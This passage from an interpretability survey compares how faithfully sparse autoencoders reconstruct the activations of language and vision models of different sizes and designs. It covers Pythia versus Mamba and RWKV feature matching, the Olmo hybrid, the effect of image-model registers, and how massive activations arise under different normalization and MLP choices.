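The autoencoder's advantage over fixed components therefore hardly changes with size. Most of the upward trend matches the growth in variance that any 64 fixed directions leave unexplained as models get wider. This supports matching models by width in comparisons, rather than reading the trend as evidence that larger Pythia models have less sparse activations.

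The autoencoders' own training may account for some of the remaining difference, since small and large dictionaries were trained for the same amount. In Pythia-70M, 98% of the features were active on more than about one token in a thousand, compared with 80% in Pythia-1.4B and 56% in Pythia-6.9B. Counting only those features, the largest model's dictionary was about 2.2 times the model's width, not 4 times. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder on GPT-2 needs to converge grows roughly as the number of features to the power 0.6. By that rule, a dictionary of 16,384 features needs about 3.5 times as much training as one of 2,048.

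Splice cost falls from 70M to 1.4B, then more than doubles at 6.9B. Pythia-1.4B has twice the content FVU of Pythia-70M but a lower splice cost. Because Pythia-1.4B predicts better, a bad reconstruction should degrade its predictions more. Since its splice cost is lower instead, the errors in its activations must fall more often in directions that have little effect on later layers. Within a single family, then, a larger model can be harder to reconstruct by one score and easier by the other.

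Other properties also change with size in these comparisons. The larger Pythia models trained on fewer tokens per parameter, and the 70M model trained on deduplicated text. Gao and colleagues describe a common training setup for the GPT-4 series but do not give token counts, so tokens per parameter may have changed with size there too.

### Depth within one model

Fidelity varies considerably even between layers of one model. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on three layers of Pythia-1.4B. Splicing gave a loss of 3.25 nats at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23. The original model's loss is the same for all three, so splicing raised the loss by 0.44 nats more at layer 23, the last layer, than at layer 12. The largest difference between any two of the nine models in their main comparison was 0.16 nats.

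Content FVU also varies with depth. Delisle and Tan evaluated released Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, each with 16,384 features and an L0 between 114 and 127. Content FVU was 0.236 at layer 9, 0.282 at layer 21 and 0.263 at layer 35. Layer 21 had the highest error despite having the highest L0.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, propose that the shape of the activations explains such differences. They used 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer ℓ, they fitted the error *L* to dictionary size and sparsity:

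$$\ln L_\ell = a_\ell + \beta_\ell \ln n + \delta_\ell \ln k + \gamma_\ell \ln n\,\ln k.$$

The rate at which error falls with dictionary size is then α = −(β + γ ln *k*). They compared this rate across layers at *k* = 50. Their error measure divides each token's squared error by that token's squared length, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate it as they dominate FVU.

They then described the activations at each layer using four properties. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally, which can be much smaller than the model width. Curvature measures how far a neighbourhood of activations departs from a flat plane, and tangent variation measures how quickly that plane's orientation changes between nearby points. Heterogeneity measures how much intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

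A simplified calculation shows why the first two should matter. Suppose activations lie on a curved surface of dimension *m*, and an autoencoder covers it with *n* flat patches. Each patch has a radius *r* proportional to *n* to the power −1/*m*. The surface departs from a flat patch by an amount proportional to its curvature κ times *r*², so

$$\text{squared error} \propto \kappa^2 r^4 \propto \kappa^2\, n^{-4/m}.$$

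With 10 local dimensions, the error would fall as *n* to the power −0.4, and with 20 only as *n* to the power −0.2. Greater curvature would raise the error at every dictionary size without changing the rate. Real autoencoders combine features more flexibly, but Zaher and colleagues found a similar pattern on 150 synthetic surfaces with independently varied dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension governed how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature governed the error that remained at the largest size.

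In both Gemma models, the geometric properties predicted the rate α better than depth alone at layers left out of the fit, including when whole blocks of neighbouring layers were left out. Leaving out blocks matters because adjacent layers are so similar that a predictor could otherwise estimate α at one layer by copying the value from its neighbour.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from synthetic surfaces. Only two dictionary sizes are available at every layer, 16,000 and 65,000 features for the 2B model and 16,000 and 128,000 for the 9B. Two sizes are enough to estimate a slope but not to tell whether the error is levelling off. Zaher and colleagues could estimate an error floor only at the six layers with more sizes, where the floors followed the predicted order. They could also only observe the geometry of Gemma's layers, not change it, so another property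 that varies with depth could be responsible.

Both subject models also come from one family, so the results do not show whether geometry explains differences between Gemma and other families. If it does, matching two families at half depth would not be enough for a fair comparison, because intrinsic dimension and curvature might peak earlier in one than in the other. Measuring several layers in each model would show whether a fidelity gap exists throughout the network or depends on the layer chosen.

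## Different architectures trained on the same data

Researchers have barely measured how training text and tokenizers affect fidelity, so they cannot correct for differences in either when comparing model families. They can avoid this problem by using a same-data suite, a set of models that differ in size or design but share a training corpus and a tokenizer. The best-studied suite consists of the Pythia transformers and two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, all trained on the Pile.

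### What a shared corpus leaves unmatched

Training both models on the same corpus with the same tokenizer removes two of the confounders in comparing autoencoder fidelity across architectures. Both models split a passage into the same tokens, so researchers can directly compare how much splicing in an autoencoder raises each model's loss, even token by token.

Developers may still train on different amounts of the same corpus, in a different order or at a different learning rate. Their models may also differ in depth, parameter count and whether they use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score the vocabulary at the output (tied embeddings).

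Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M match on some of these properties:

| | Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus and tokenizer | The Pile, about 50,000 tokens | Same |
| Width | 768 | 768 |
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Mixing between tokens | Attention | Short convolution and recurrent state |
| Embeddings | Untied | Tied |
| Parameters | 162 million | About 130 million |
| Parameters without embeddings | About 85 million | About 91 million |

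Most of the gap in parameter count comes from Pythia's second embedding table. The gap in depth comes partly from how layers are counted, since a transformer layer has separate attention and MLP blocks, while a single Mamba block does both jobs. The Mamba block combines each token with the few before it, updates a recurrent state that carries information from earlier text, and multiplies the result by a gate.

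### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked whether Pythia and Mamba learn the same features. They trained one autoencoder, with a sparsity penalty, on the residual stream after each layer, giving 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. Each autoencoder had 24,576 features, or 32 times the model width.

They then ran both models on the same million tokens of SlimPajama and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature *i*, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature *j* with the most similar responses:

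$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big),$$

where *v* is a feature's list of one million activations. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion.

The average best match was 0.681. This is far above chance, since a random autoencoder of the same size and sparsity would average above 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Matching individual neurons instead of autoencoder features gave an average of only 0.291.

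Matched features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. A feature in Pythia's layer *l* usually had its best match near Mamba's layer 2*l*. In one such pair, features in Pythia's layer 6 and Mamba's layer 12 both responded to the phrase "more or less".

### Subtracting one comparison from the next

An average of 0.681 is hard to interpret alone, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model learn different features. Wang and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons. Matching Pythia's features to those of new autoencoders, trained on the same model with a different seed, gave 0.806. Matching them to the features of a second Pythia model, whose training seed changed both its initial weights and its data order, gave 0.725.

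The first comparison changes only the autoencoder, the second also changes the subject model's training run, and the third changes the architecture as well. If each drop is due to the added change, retraining the transformer lowers the average by 0.081 and switching to Mamba lowers it by another 0.044.

In the first version of the paper, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and the averages were 0.81, 0.76 and 0.74. The published version repeats the comparison in several other settings:

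| Setting | New autoencoder seed | Second Pythia | Mamba | Fall from retraining | Further fall from Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| OpenWebText | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Computer code | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.062 | 0.032 |
| TopK autoencoders | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
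| 2.8B models | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.031 | 0.055 |

The order is the same in every row, but the sizes of the steps vary. On computer code and in the 2.8B models, switching to Mamba lowers the average more than retraining does. The second Pythia model in the 2.8B row is Pythia-2.8B-v0, an earlier release that may differ in more than its seed.

Wang and colleagues also subtract the scores feature by feature:

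$$d_i = \rho_i^{\text{Pythia}\to\text{Mamba}} - \rho_i^{\text{Pythia}\to\text{second Pythia}}.$$

The subtraction is meant to cancel the influence of a feature's complexity. Features that respond to a single token often have matches that score close to 1. Those with a broader theme usually score between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples. Both terms in *d* concern the same Pythia feature, so its complexity should affect them about equally. The evidence for this explanation includes complexity ratings by GPT-4o, which accounted for only 29% of the variance in human ratings of 64 features.

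More than 60% of the differences were within 0.05 of zero, and 90% lay between −0.23 and 0.07. If the differences near zero cancel out, the remaining 40% must average about −0.11 to give the overall mean of −0.044. A minority of Pythia's features therefore match Mamba much worse than they match another Pythia.

Some features will match a second Pythia model better than a third by chance, so this spread needs a third Pythia model as a control to measure how often that happens. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

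### Does the last step isolate architecture?

The last subtraction isolates the effect of architecture only if Mamba and the second Pythia are otherwise the same. But they also differ in depth, and only Mamba has tied embeddings. Wang and colleagues do not discuss whether the developers used the same learning rate or number of training tokens. The 0.044 therefore includes the effects of depth and tied embeddings, along with those of any differences in training.

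Depth also affects the score directly. The search through Mamba covers 24 autoencoders and 589,824 features, twice as many as the search through the second Pythia. A larger pool gives each feature a better chance of a high match, so Mamba looks more similar than it would with equal pools. The bias may be small, since doubling every dictionary moved the averages by at most 0.02, but the drops attributed to architecture are only 0.02 to 0.055.

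Reversing the direction of the search changes the result more. Mamba's features match Pythia's with an average similarity of 0.74, while the second Pythia's features match the first's with an average of 0.71. By the same subtraction, changing the architecture would raise similarity by 0.03. Wang and colleagues explain that Mamba has a larger share of simple features, which are easier to match. Its first five layers mostly resemble Pythia's first two. So the averages depend on both how similar corresponding features are and how many of each model's layers hold simple features.

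There is also only one Mamba model and one retrained Pythia at each size, so averaging over 294,912 Pythia features cannot show how much the means would change with another training run.

### RWKV

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV-169M, a recurrent network that, like a transformer, can process a whole training text in parallel. The table shows how closely, on average, each feature of the row's model matches its best counterpart in the column's model.

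| Features of | Matched in Pythia | Matched in Mamba | Matched in RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.72 (second Pythia) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |

RWKV's features have poor matches in both other models, but those models' features have fairly good matches in RWKV. RWKV's dictionaries would produce this pattern if they contained useful features along with many noisy ones. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that autoencoder training may explain RWKV's lower scores, and they decline to conclude that Mamba is closer to transformers than RWKV is.

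Fidelity figures would help to explain the low similarity. If RWKV's autoencoders reconstructed its activations much less accurately than the other models' autoencoders reconstructed theirs at the same L0, poor autoencoders would be a likely cause. If fidelity were equal, a difference between the models would be more plausible.

### Similar features do not imply similar fidelity

Autoencoders trained with different random seeds can have similar fidelity but learn different features. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same MLP in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders trained on a vision model shared 29%, although their content FVU varied by less than 1%. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those trained with a sparsity penalty, which is consistent with the lower TopK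 scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

FVU can also differ between two models whose features respond identically. Suppose one model's activations are a sparse sum with variance 1, and an autoencoder leaves 0.10 of it unexplained. A second model has the same sparse sum plus unstructured noise with variance 0.25, which the autoencoder ignores. Every feature responds identically in the two models, so all the correlations are 1, but FVU rises from 0.10 to (0.10 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.28.

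Wang and colleagues don't report FVU, L0 or splice cost for any of their autoencoders. Their only comment related to fidelity is about Pythia's final layer, whose features don't follow the usual pattern of matching at the same relative depth. They suggest the residual stream there may be different enough to reduce the autoencoder's quality.

Delisle and Tan report fidelity figures for Pythia-160M, as does *Aligned Training* (2026), which evaluates three types of autoencoder on layer 8 by explained variance and loss recovered. The comparison still needs a matching measurement on Mamba, which may require new autoencoders, since Nagaraj and colleagues had to train their own.

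### Applying the nested comparison to fidelity

Similarity describes a pair of autoencoders, while each autoencoder has its own FVU. The nested comparison therefore has to use differences in FVU. Let an autoencoder's fidelity be

$$F = \mu_a + u + e,$$

where μ is the average for architecture *a*, *u* is the deviation due to the subject model's seed, with variance σ²ᵤ, and *e* is the deviation due to the autoencoder's seed, with variance σ²ₑ. If both architectures have the same variances, the average squared differences between two autoencoders are

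$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{autoencoder}} &= 2\sigma_e^2,\\
D_{\text{model}} &= 2\sigma_e^2 + 2\sigma_u^2,\\
D_{\text{architecture}} &= 2\sigma_e^2 + 2\sigma_u^2 + (\mu_A-\mu_B)^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the second line from the third leaves the squared effect of architecture, plus the effects of anything else that differs between the designs. Squared differences can be subtracted this way because independent variances add. Squaring removes the direction of the effect, so a researcher would also report the signed difference between the two averages.

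Suppose the autoencoder seed has a standard deviation of 0.001, the model seed has one of 0.006, and the true difference between architectures is 0.010. The average squared difference in fidelity is then 2 millionths between autoencoders trained on the same model, 74 millionths between models of the same architecture, and 174 millionths between models of different architectures. Subtracting 74 from 174 gives 100 millionths, the square of 0.010. With only one model of each architecture, however, the observed gap has a standard deviation of about 0.0086 and could easily fall anywhere from −0.007 to 0.027. PolyPythias supplies the extra Pythia runs, but a full comparison would also need several runs of Mamba.

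The same calculation works for splice cost. For either score, researchers have to choose which layers to compare. Pairing Pythia's layer *l* with Mamba's layer 2*l* would give 12 comparisons at equal relative depth. L0 and dictionary size should also match, which is straightforward because the two models have the same width.

Mismatched autoencoders can distort comparisons between architectures. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) compares a Mamba model and a transformer by counting selective features, which it links to market conditions. The paper withdraws an earlier count of 283 for Mamba and 170 for the transformer, which used autoencoders of different dimensions. With a width of 256, a dictionary of 1,024 features and 32 active features in both models, the counts were 115 for Mamba and 20 for the transformer.

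The residual stream suits this comparison because it plays the same role in both architectures. Mamba's later layers compute their recurrent states from it, so replacing the stream at every position also changes all of those states.

An autoencoder can instead describe the recurrent state. In *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), each feature is a matrix with the same shape as the update that a token makes to the state. In a small Qwen3.5 model that mixes recurrent and attention layers, replacing an update with a learned feature was, in 92.4% of cases, less disruptive to the final predictions than deleting the update. Young excludes standard attention from the method's scope, so this score has no direct counterpart in a transformer.

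### Other suites with more than one architecture

Several other groups of models allow a similar comparison, with varying degrees of control.

| Models | What they share | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia | The Pile | Tokenizer (Pythia's is different), sizes |
| Nvidia's 8B transformer, Mamba-2 and hybrid | Training tokens, approximate size | Details of each design beyond how it mixes tokens |
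| OLMo-7B and OLMoE-1B-7B | Developer, tokens per training step | Corpus, number of tokens, active parameters |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | Tokenizer, approximate number of tokens, most of the recipe | Width, data mix, learning-rate schedule, later training |

Apart from the Pile models, none of these suites seems to have a published fidelity comparison between its designs.

GPT-Neo and GPT-J, earlier transformers from EleutherAI, use GPT-2's tokenizer, so comparing either with Pythia controls for the corpus but not the tokenizer. Nvidia's suite controls for both at a much larger scale, with a transformer, a model based on Mamba-2 (a later version of Mamba) and a hybrid of the two.

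OLMo and OLMoE differ in their training data as well as in OLMoE's use of mixture-of-experts layers. According to *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), OLMo-7B trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of the Dolma corpus, while OLMoE trained on 5 trillion tokens from a blend of Dolma and another corpus, with more weight on code and mathematics. OLMoE also uses about 1.3 billion parameters for each token. A difference in autoencoder fidelity between the two models could come from the experts, the data or the longer training.

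### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

The closest recent pair at full scale comes from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Olmo 3 7B, a transformer in which three-quarters of the layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that stores earlier text in a matrix, and kept attention in the rest. They pretrained the hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens, as with Olmo 3.

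Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, treat the two as a matched pair and attribute their differences in loss mainly to architecture. They describe the data mixture as closely matched. Yet Merrill and colleagues list several changes, including to the data:

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 4,096 | 3,840 |
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
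| Pretraining data | Mix for Olmo 3 7B | Improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning rate | Falls in several stages | Falls along a cosine curve |
| Rotary positions after long-context training | Kept, with adjusted frequencies | Removed |

The hybrid also used twice the batch size in mid-training, a later training stage on selected data. Merrill and colleagues saw similar early benchmark trends when they tried the original data mix, so the change of data may have had little effect on benchmarks, but its effect on fidelity, if any, is unknown.

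The difference in width would probably matter less. If content FVU grows with width as a power law, at the rate seen in Delisle and Tan's models with PC1 bypass, the hybrid's narrower stream would lower it by only about 2%. Removing rotary positions is a more serious problem for studying recurrence, because it means the released models differ in two architectural components. Checkpoints from before long-context training would avoid this problem.

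Li and Merrill's method could also make a fidelity comparison more informative. They subtract the two models' losses on each token and average the differences by type of token. The hybrid's loss was lower by 0.038 nats on content words and 0.024 on function words, but its advantage nearly vanished on repeated phrases, which attention can copy from earlier text. The same pairing would work for splice cost:

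$$g_i = \big[\ell_i^{\text{transformer}}(\hat{x})-\ell_i^{\text{transformer}}(x)\big] - \big[\ell_i^{\text{hybrid}}(\hat{x})-\ell_i^{\text{hybrid}}(x)\big],$$

where ℓ is the loss on token *i* with the reconstructed or original activation. A positive value means that reconstruction harms the transformer more. If the gap appeared mainly on repeated phrases, for example, it would suggest that the autoencoder loses information the transformer needs for copying.

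Training autoencoders on smaller models could make it possible to compare architectures without the differences in data and learning rate that separate the released 7B pair. Merrill and colleagues ran comparisons they describe as fully controlled, including architecture experiments on models with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Li and Merrill mention development runs of a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model at that size.

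## Changing one component, from scratch or in a trained model

Merrill and colleagues' billion-parameter runs change the architecture and keep the rest of training fixed, which is the kind of experiment needed to measure Δ, the effect of one component. Several other teams have trained language models that differ in a single part. Most of them wanted to stabilize training or make quantization (storing a model's numbers in fewer bits) easier, so they measured loss and extreme activations rather than autoencoder fidelity. Delisle and Tan measured fidelity with and without a component, but in an image model.

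### Registers in an image model

DINOv2, an image model from Meta, is a transformer whose tokens are small patches of a picture. Some background patches have massive activations because the model reuses them to store intermediate results. A register is an extra token that contains no part of the picture and gives the model another place to store these results. Registers count as architecture because they change the model's computation rather than its data.

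Delisle and Tan tested registers in a version of DINOv2 that its developers had trained with four registers, and in the ordinary version, which they edited without retraining. To make the edit, they ran 32 images through the model and found the patches whose activations were more than ten times the median length. They ranked the MLP neurons in the first nine layers by their activity on those patches, then redirected the top 2 or the top 50 to an added register. They trained autoencoders on each version with 6,144 features and an average L0 of 32, using only the patch activations after layer 8.

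| Version of DINOv2 | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Edited, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Edited, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Redirecting 50 neurons raises total FVU 32-fold but content FVU by only 25%. Most of the rise in total FVU comes from losing a dominant direction that the autoencoder reconstructed almost perfectly. If content FVU had stayed at 0.343 while PC1's share fell to 4%, total FVU would still have risen to about 0.33.

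The 25% increase in content FVU may overstate how much harder the content became to reconstruct. Without registers, PC1 is the direction of the massive activations. After the edit, PC1 is an ordinary direction that the autoencoder reconstructs better than average, but content FVU still excludes it. Including it gives an FVU of 0.415 and reduces the increase to 21%. The extreme patches may also have had some easily reconstructed variance outside PC1, as extreme tokens apparently did in Qwen 2.5 7B.

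The edit keeps the trained weights, so the versions with and without it share their data, training length and random seed. This makes the comparison very clean, but it only shows the effect of adding a register to a model trained without one. A model trained with registers can adapt to them, but it comes from a separate training run, so chance differences between runs also affect its score. Here the two methods nearly agree, with content FVUs of 0.429 and 0.441, so the edit seems to be a good substitute for training with registers. The standard deviation across autoencoder seeds was at most 0.0024, but there is only one subject model of each kind.

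### How massive activations form in language models

In DINOv2, a component that removed massive activations changed total FVU enormously and content FVU moderately. Experiments on language models cover the earlier step, how a component affects massive activations.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how these extreme values arise in released Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLP blocks write them into the residual stream. They stay there through the middle layers because each block adds to the stream and later additions are hundreds of times smaller. One or more blocks near the end then cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign. Qwen 2.5 7B has 56 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. The extreme values enter at blocks 8 and 10 and leave at blocks 54 and 55, so an autoencoder attached to the middle of the network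 receives activations that contain them.

A gated MLP suits this job because it multiplies two numbers computed from the same input *x*. For the tokens in question, the gate's nonlinear function hardly changes its input. If the two numbers also come from nearly parallel directions, the output at an affected coordinate *k* is roughly

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2,$$

where *s* is a direction shared by all the affected coordinates and λ is a large constant for each. A token whose activation points along *s* sets off all of these coordinates at once, in nearly fixed proportions. The first token of a text almost always does so. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

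One principal component can account for so much of the variance because the proportions are fixed. After the early MLP, the affected tokens point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1, so the variance they add lies along a single line.

When a later block normalizes an activation with these values, it divides the vector by its length, so the few huge coordinates dominate and the rest shrink to almost nothing. The block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the token was. Attention heads can attend to this vector by default, which is one way attention sinks arise.

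### One 7B design, one setting changed at a time

To find out which design choices matter, Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of DCLM, a public web corpus. They then trained variants that each changed one setting. For each variant they recorded perplexity (the exponential of the loss), the largest activation, and the sink ratio, a measure of how widespread attention sinks are, taken from earlier work by Gu and colleagues.

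The largest activation is not an FVU, but a simple calculation indicates how much it could matter. Suppose that PC1 holds 97% of the variance in the baseline model, about the same as in Llama 3.1 8B, and that content FVU is 0.15 in every variant. Suppose also that ordinary activations and the number of extreme tokens stay the same. If a variant's largest activation is *r* times the baseline's, the variance from extreme values changes by *r*², so

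$$\text{total FVU} = \frac{0.15}{1 + 32.3\,r^2}.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula. The other columns are measurements.

| Kind of change | Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Illustrative total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 0.0045 |
| Architecture | RMSNorm after each block as well as before it | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 | 0.094 |
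| Architecture | As above, but input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 | 0.147 |
| Architecture | A tanh function on each coordinate instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 | 0.143 |
| Architecture | Attention gate for each head, computed from the activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 | 0.139 |
| Architecture | Plain MLP instead of gated | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 | 0.0057 |
| Training | 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 | 0.017 |
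| Training | A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 | 0.027 |
| Training | No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 | 0.0004 |
| Training | Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 0.00005 |

Total FVU could therefore vary more than a thousandfold between models whose content can be reconstructed equally well, and several of the variants predict text about equally well. The measurements are reported without the spread across seeds, so a small gap, such as 3,369 versus 3,818, might be noise, but the large gaps are unlikely to be.

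### Where normalization goes

Adding RMSNorm after each block cut the largest activation to about a seventh of its original size. RMSNorm gives each block's output a fixed length before a learned rescaling, so a single MLP can no longer add an arbitrarily large value to the stream. At a width of 4,096, no coordinate can exceed 64 before the rescaling. The learned scale and the accumulation over many blocks can still raise the total well beyond that, here to 520.

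Gemma 2 has this arrangement, and its two models had the lowest PC1 shares in Delisle and Tan's comparison of released models, at about 70% and 78%. The controlled experiment suggests that normalization after each block helps explain Gemma's high total FVU, but it does not explain the exact values. The formula above gives a PC1 share of about 37% for a largest activation of 520, but output normalization may also shrink ordinary activations, and Gemma differs from the baseline in many other ways.

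Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, studied the same placement with more repetition. They trained models of 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on 30 billion tokens each and with five random seeds. They compared Post-LN, which normalizes the stream after each addition, Pre-LN, which normalizes only each block's input, and Peri-LN, which normalizes each block's input and output. Their Peri-LN also normalizes the embeddings, which is a second difference from Pre-LN. In a separate test they left that step out and still saw fewer gradient spikes and a lower loss than with Pre-LN.

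| Parameters | Loss, Post-LN | Loss, Pre-LN | Loss, Peri-LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.46 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| 3.2 billion | 4.43 | 3.20 | 3.11 |

With Pre-LN, the variance of the residual stream grew roughly linearly with depth at initialization but exponentially after training. With Peri-LN, each block adds an output of nearly constant variance β, so that

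$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{\ell+1}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(x_\ell) + \beta,$$

and growth stayed moderate throughout training. This difference alone would not affect FVU, which is a ratio. FVU changes only if the growth is concentrated in some tokens or directions, which is why Sun and colleagues' largest activation is more informative here than the overall variance, though still indirect.

Kim and colleagues also found that Pre-LN models ended training with more redundant hidden states, meaning that the stream's direction changed less from layer to layer. This could change what an autoencoder has to reconstruct, but whether it would raise or lower fidelity is unclear. They also found that Peri-LN reduced the standard deviation of benchmark scores across seeds by more than half. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, it fell from 1.53 to 0.34 points at 1.5 billion parameters. If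 fidelity behaves similarly, it may vary more between training runs in one design than in another, and the assumption of equal variances in the nested comparison of Pythia and Mamba would fail.

### Which normalization, and whether to have any

The choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm seems to matter less than where the normalization is placed. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, trained models of about 130 million parameters on computer code with LayerNorm, RMSNorm, and a version of RMSNorm without learned scales. All three developed outlier features, which are coordinates much larger than the rest. The version without learned scales had the most extreme ones, which counts against the theory that LayerNorm's learned parameters cause them. Outliers appeared in both Pre-LN and Post-LN models.

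He and colleagues measure outliers by kurtosis. If *s*ⱼ is the root mean square of coordinate *j* over many tokens, then

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\tfrac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\big(\tfrac1d\sum_j s_j^2\big)^2}.$$

The kurtosis is 1 if all coordinates have the same typical size and *d*, the model's width, if a single coordinate dominates. In a model of width 2,048, a kurtosis of 20 could mean that one coordinate supplies 10% of the total squared size, and a kurtosis of 1,000 could mean that it supplies 70%.

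They then designed the Outlier Protected block, which omits the usual normalization. Removing normalization alone makes a transformer hard to train, so the block replaces its useful effects. It scales down what each block adds to the stream, and it normalizes queries and keys to stop attention from collapsing onto single tokens. With 1.2 billion parameters and about 4 billion training tokens of books, it matched Pre-LN's perplexity of 13.9. Its kurtosis peaked at around 20 and was up to four orders of magnitude lower than Pre-LN's.

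This experiment changes several components at once. It compares Pre-LN with a design that removes normalization from its usual places and uses other mechanisms to perform some of its functions. That may be unavoidable, since researchers could learn little about fidelity from a model that fails to train. Sun and colleagues' tanh variant makes a simpler substitution, with a similar result. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while perplexity hardly changed. The first token still served as an attention sink in that model, so sinks do not require massive activations.

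### Attention gates and head size

Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported that gated attention reduces both sinks and massive activations. The gate multiplies an attention head's output by a learned number, so it can turn off a head that has nothing useful to add without the head directing its attention to a sink. Sun and colleagues varied what the gate could depend on.

| Gate for each head depends on | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
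|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Nothing (a fixed learned number) | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| The current activation | 6.4% | 186 |

A fixed gate halved the largest activation, and a gate that responded to the current activation reduced it about twentyfold. Gates that depended only on the token's position or its embedding did no better than fixed ones, with largest activations of 1,755 and 1,966. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the gate's ability to respond to context.

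With 32 attention heads, raising the dimension of each head from 8 to 128 increased the largest activation from 291 to 3,818, but it also added parameters and lowered the model's perplexity from 11.3 to 10.1. When Sun and colleagues held total capacity (the number of heads times their dimension) constant, the largest activation ranged from 1,205 with 512 heads of dimension 8 to 3,818 with 32 heads of dimension 128. A comparison that ignored total capacity would therefore overstate the difference due to head dimension as thirteenfold rather than threefold.

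### Plain and gated MLPs

At the same perplexity, the plain MLP produced massive activations nearly as large as the gated MLP's (3,369 versus 3,818). Llama and Gemma have gated MLPs while GPT-2 and Pythia have plain ones, which makes this component an obvious candidate for explaining differences between the families. The multiplication in a gated MLP is evidently an efficient way to make extreme values, but models can produce them without it. Sun and colleagues also found them in models whose MLPs were single linear layers (688) or which had only attention blocks (637), where the values built up gradually over several layers.

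This evidence suggests that replacing gated MLPs with plain ones would not change total FVU much through its effect on massive activations. The replacement could still change content FVU, since the two kinds of MLP may write different features into the residual stream. The choice also clearly affects how attention develops, since the sink ratio was 69.3% with the plain MLP and 46.0% with the gated one.

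A more drastic change of activation function shows that architecture can in principle determine fidelity. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary and TopK versions of Llama-style models on the same data, about 20 billion tokens of educational web text, with the same tokenizer and training settings. In all but the last two layers, the TopK models kept only the 64 largest coordinates of each hidden state and set the others to zero, a restriction phased in over the first 20% of training.

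Without any training, an autoencoder with one feature per coordinate, identity matrices for the encoder and decoder, and *k* = 64 would reconstruct every activation in such a layer exactly, for an FVU of zero. This is not guaranteed for an ordinary transformer of the same width.

The price is a weaker language model:

| Width (24 layers) | Version | Validation perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy | HellaSwag accuracy |
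|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Ordinary | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| 1,024 | TopK | 14.96 | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| 2,048 | Ordinary | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% |
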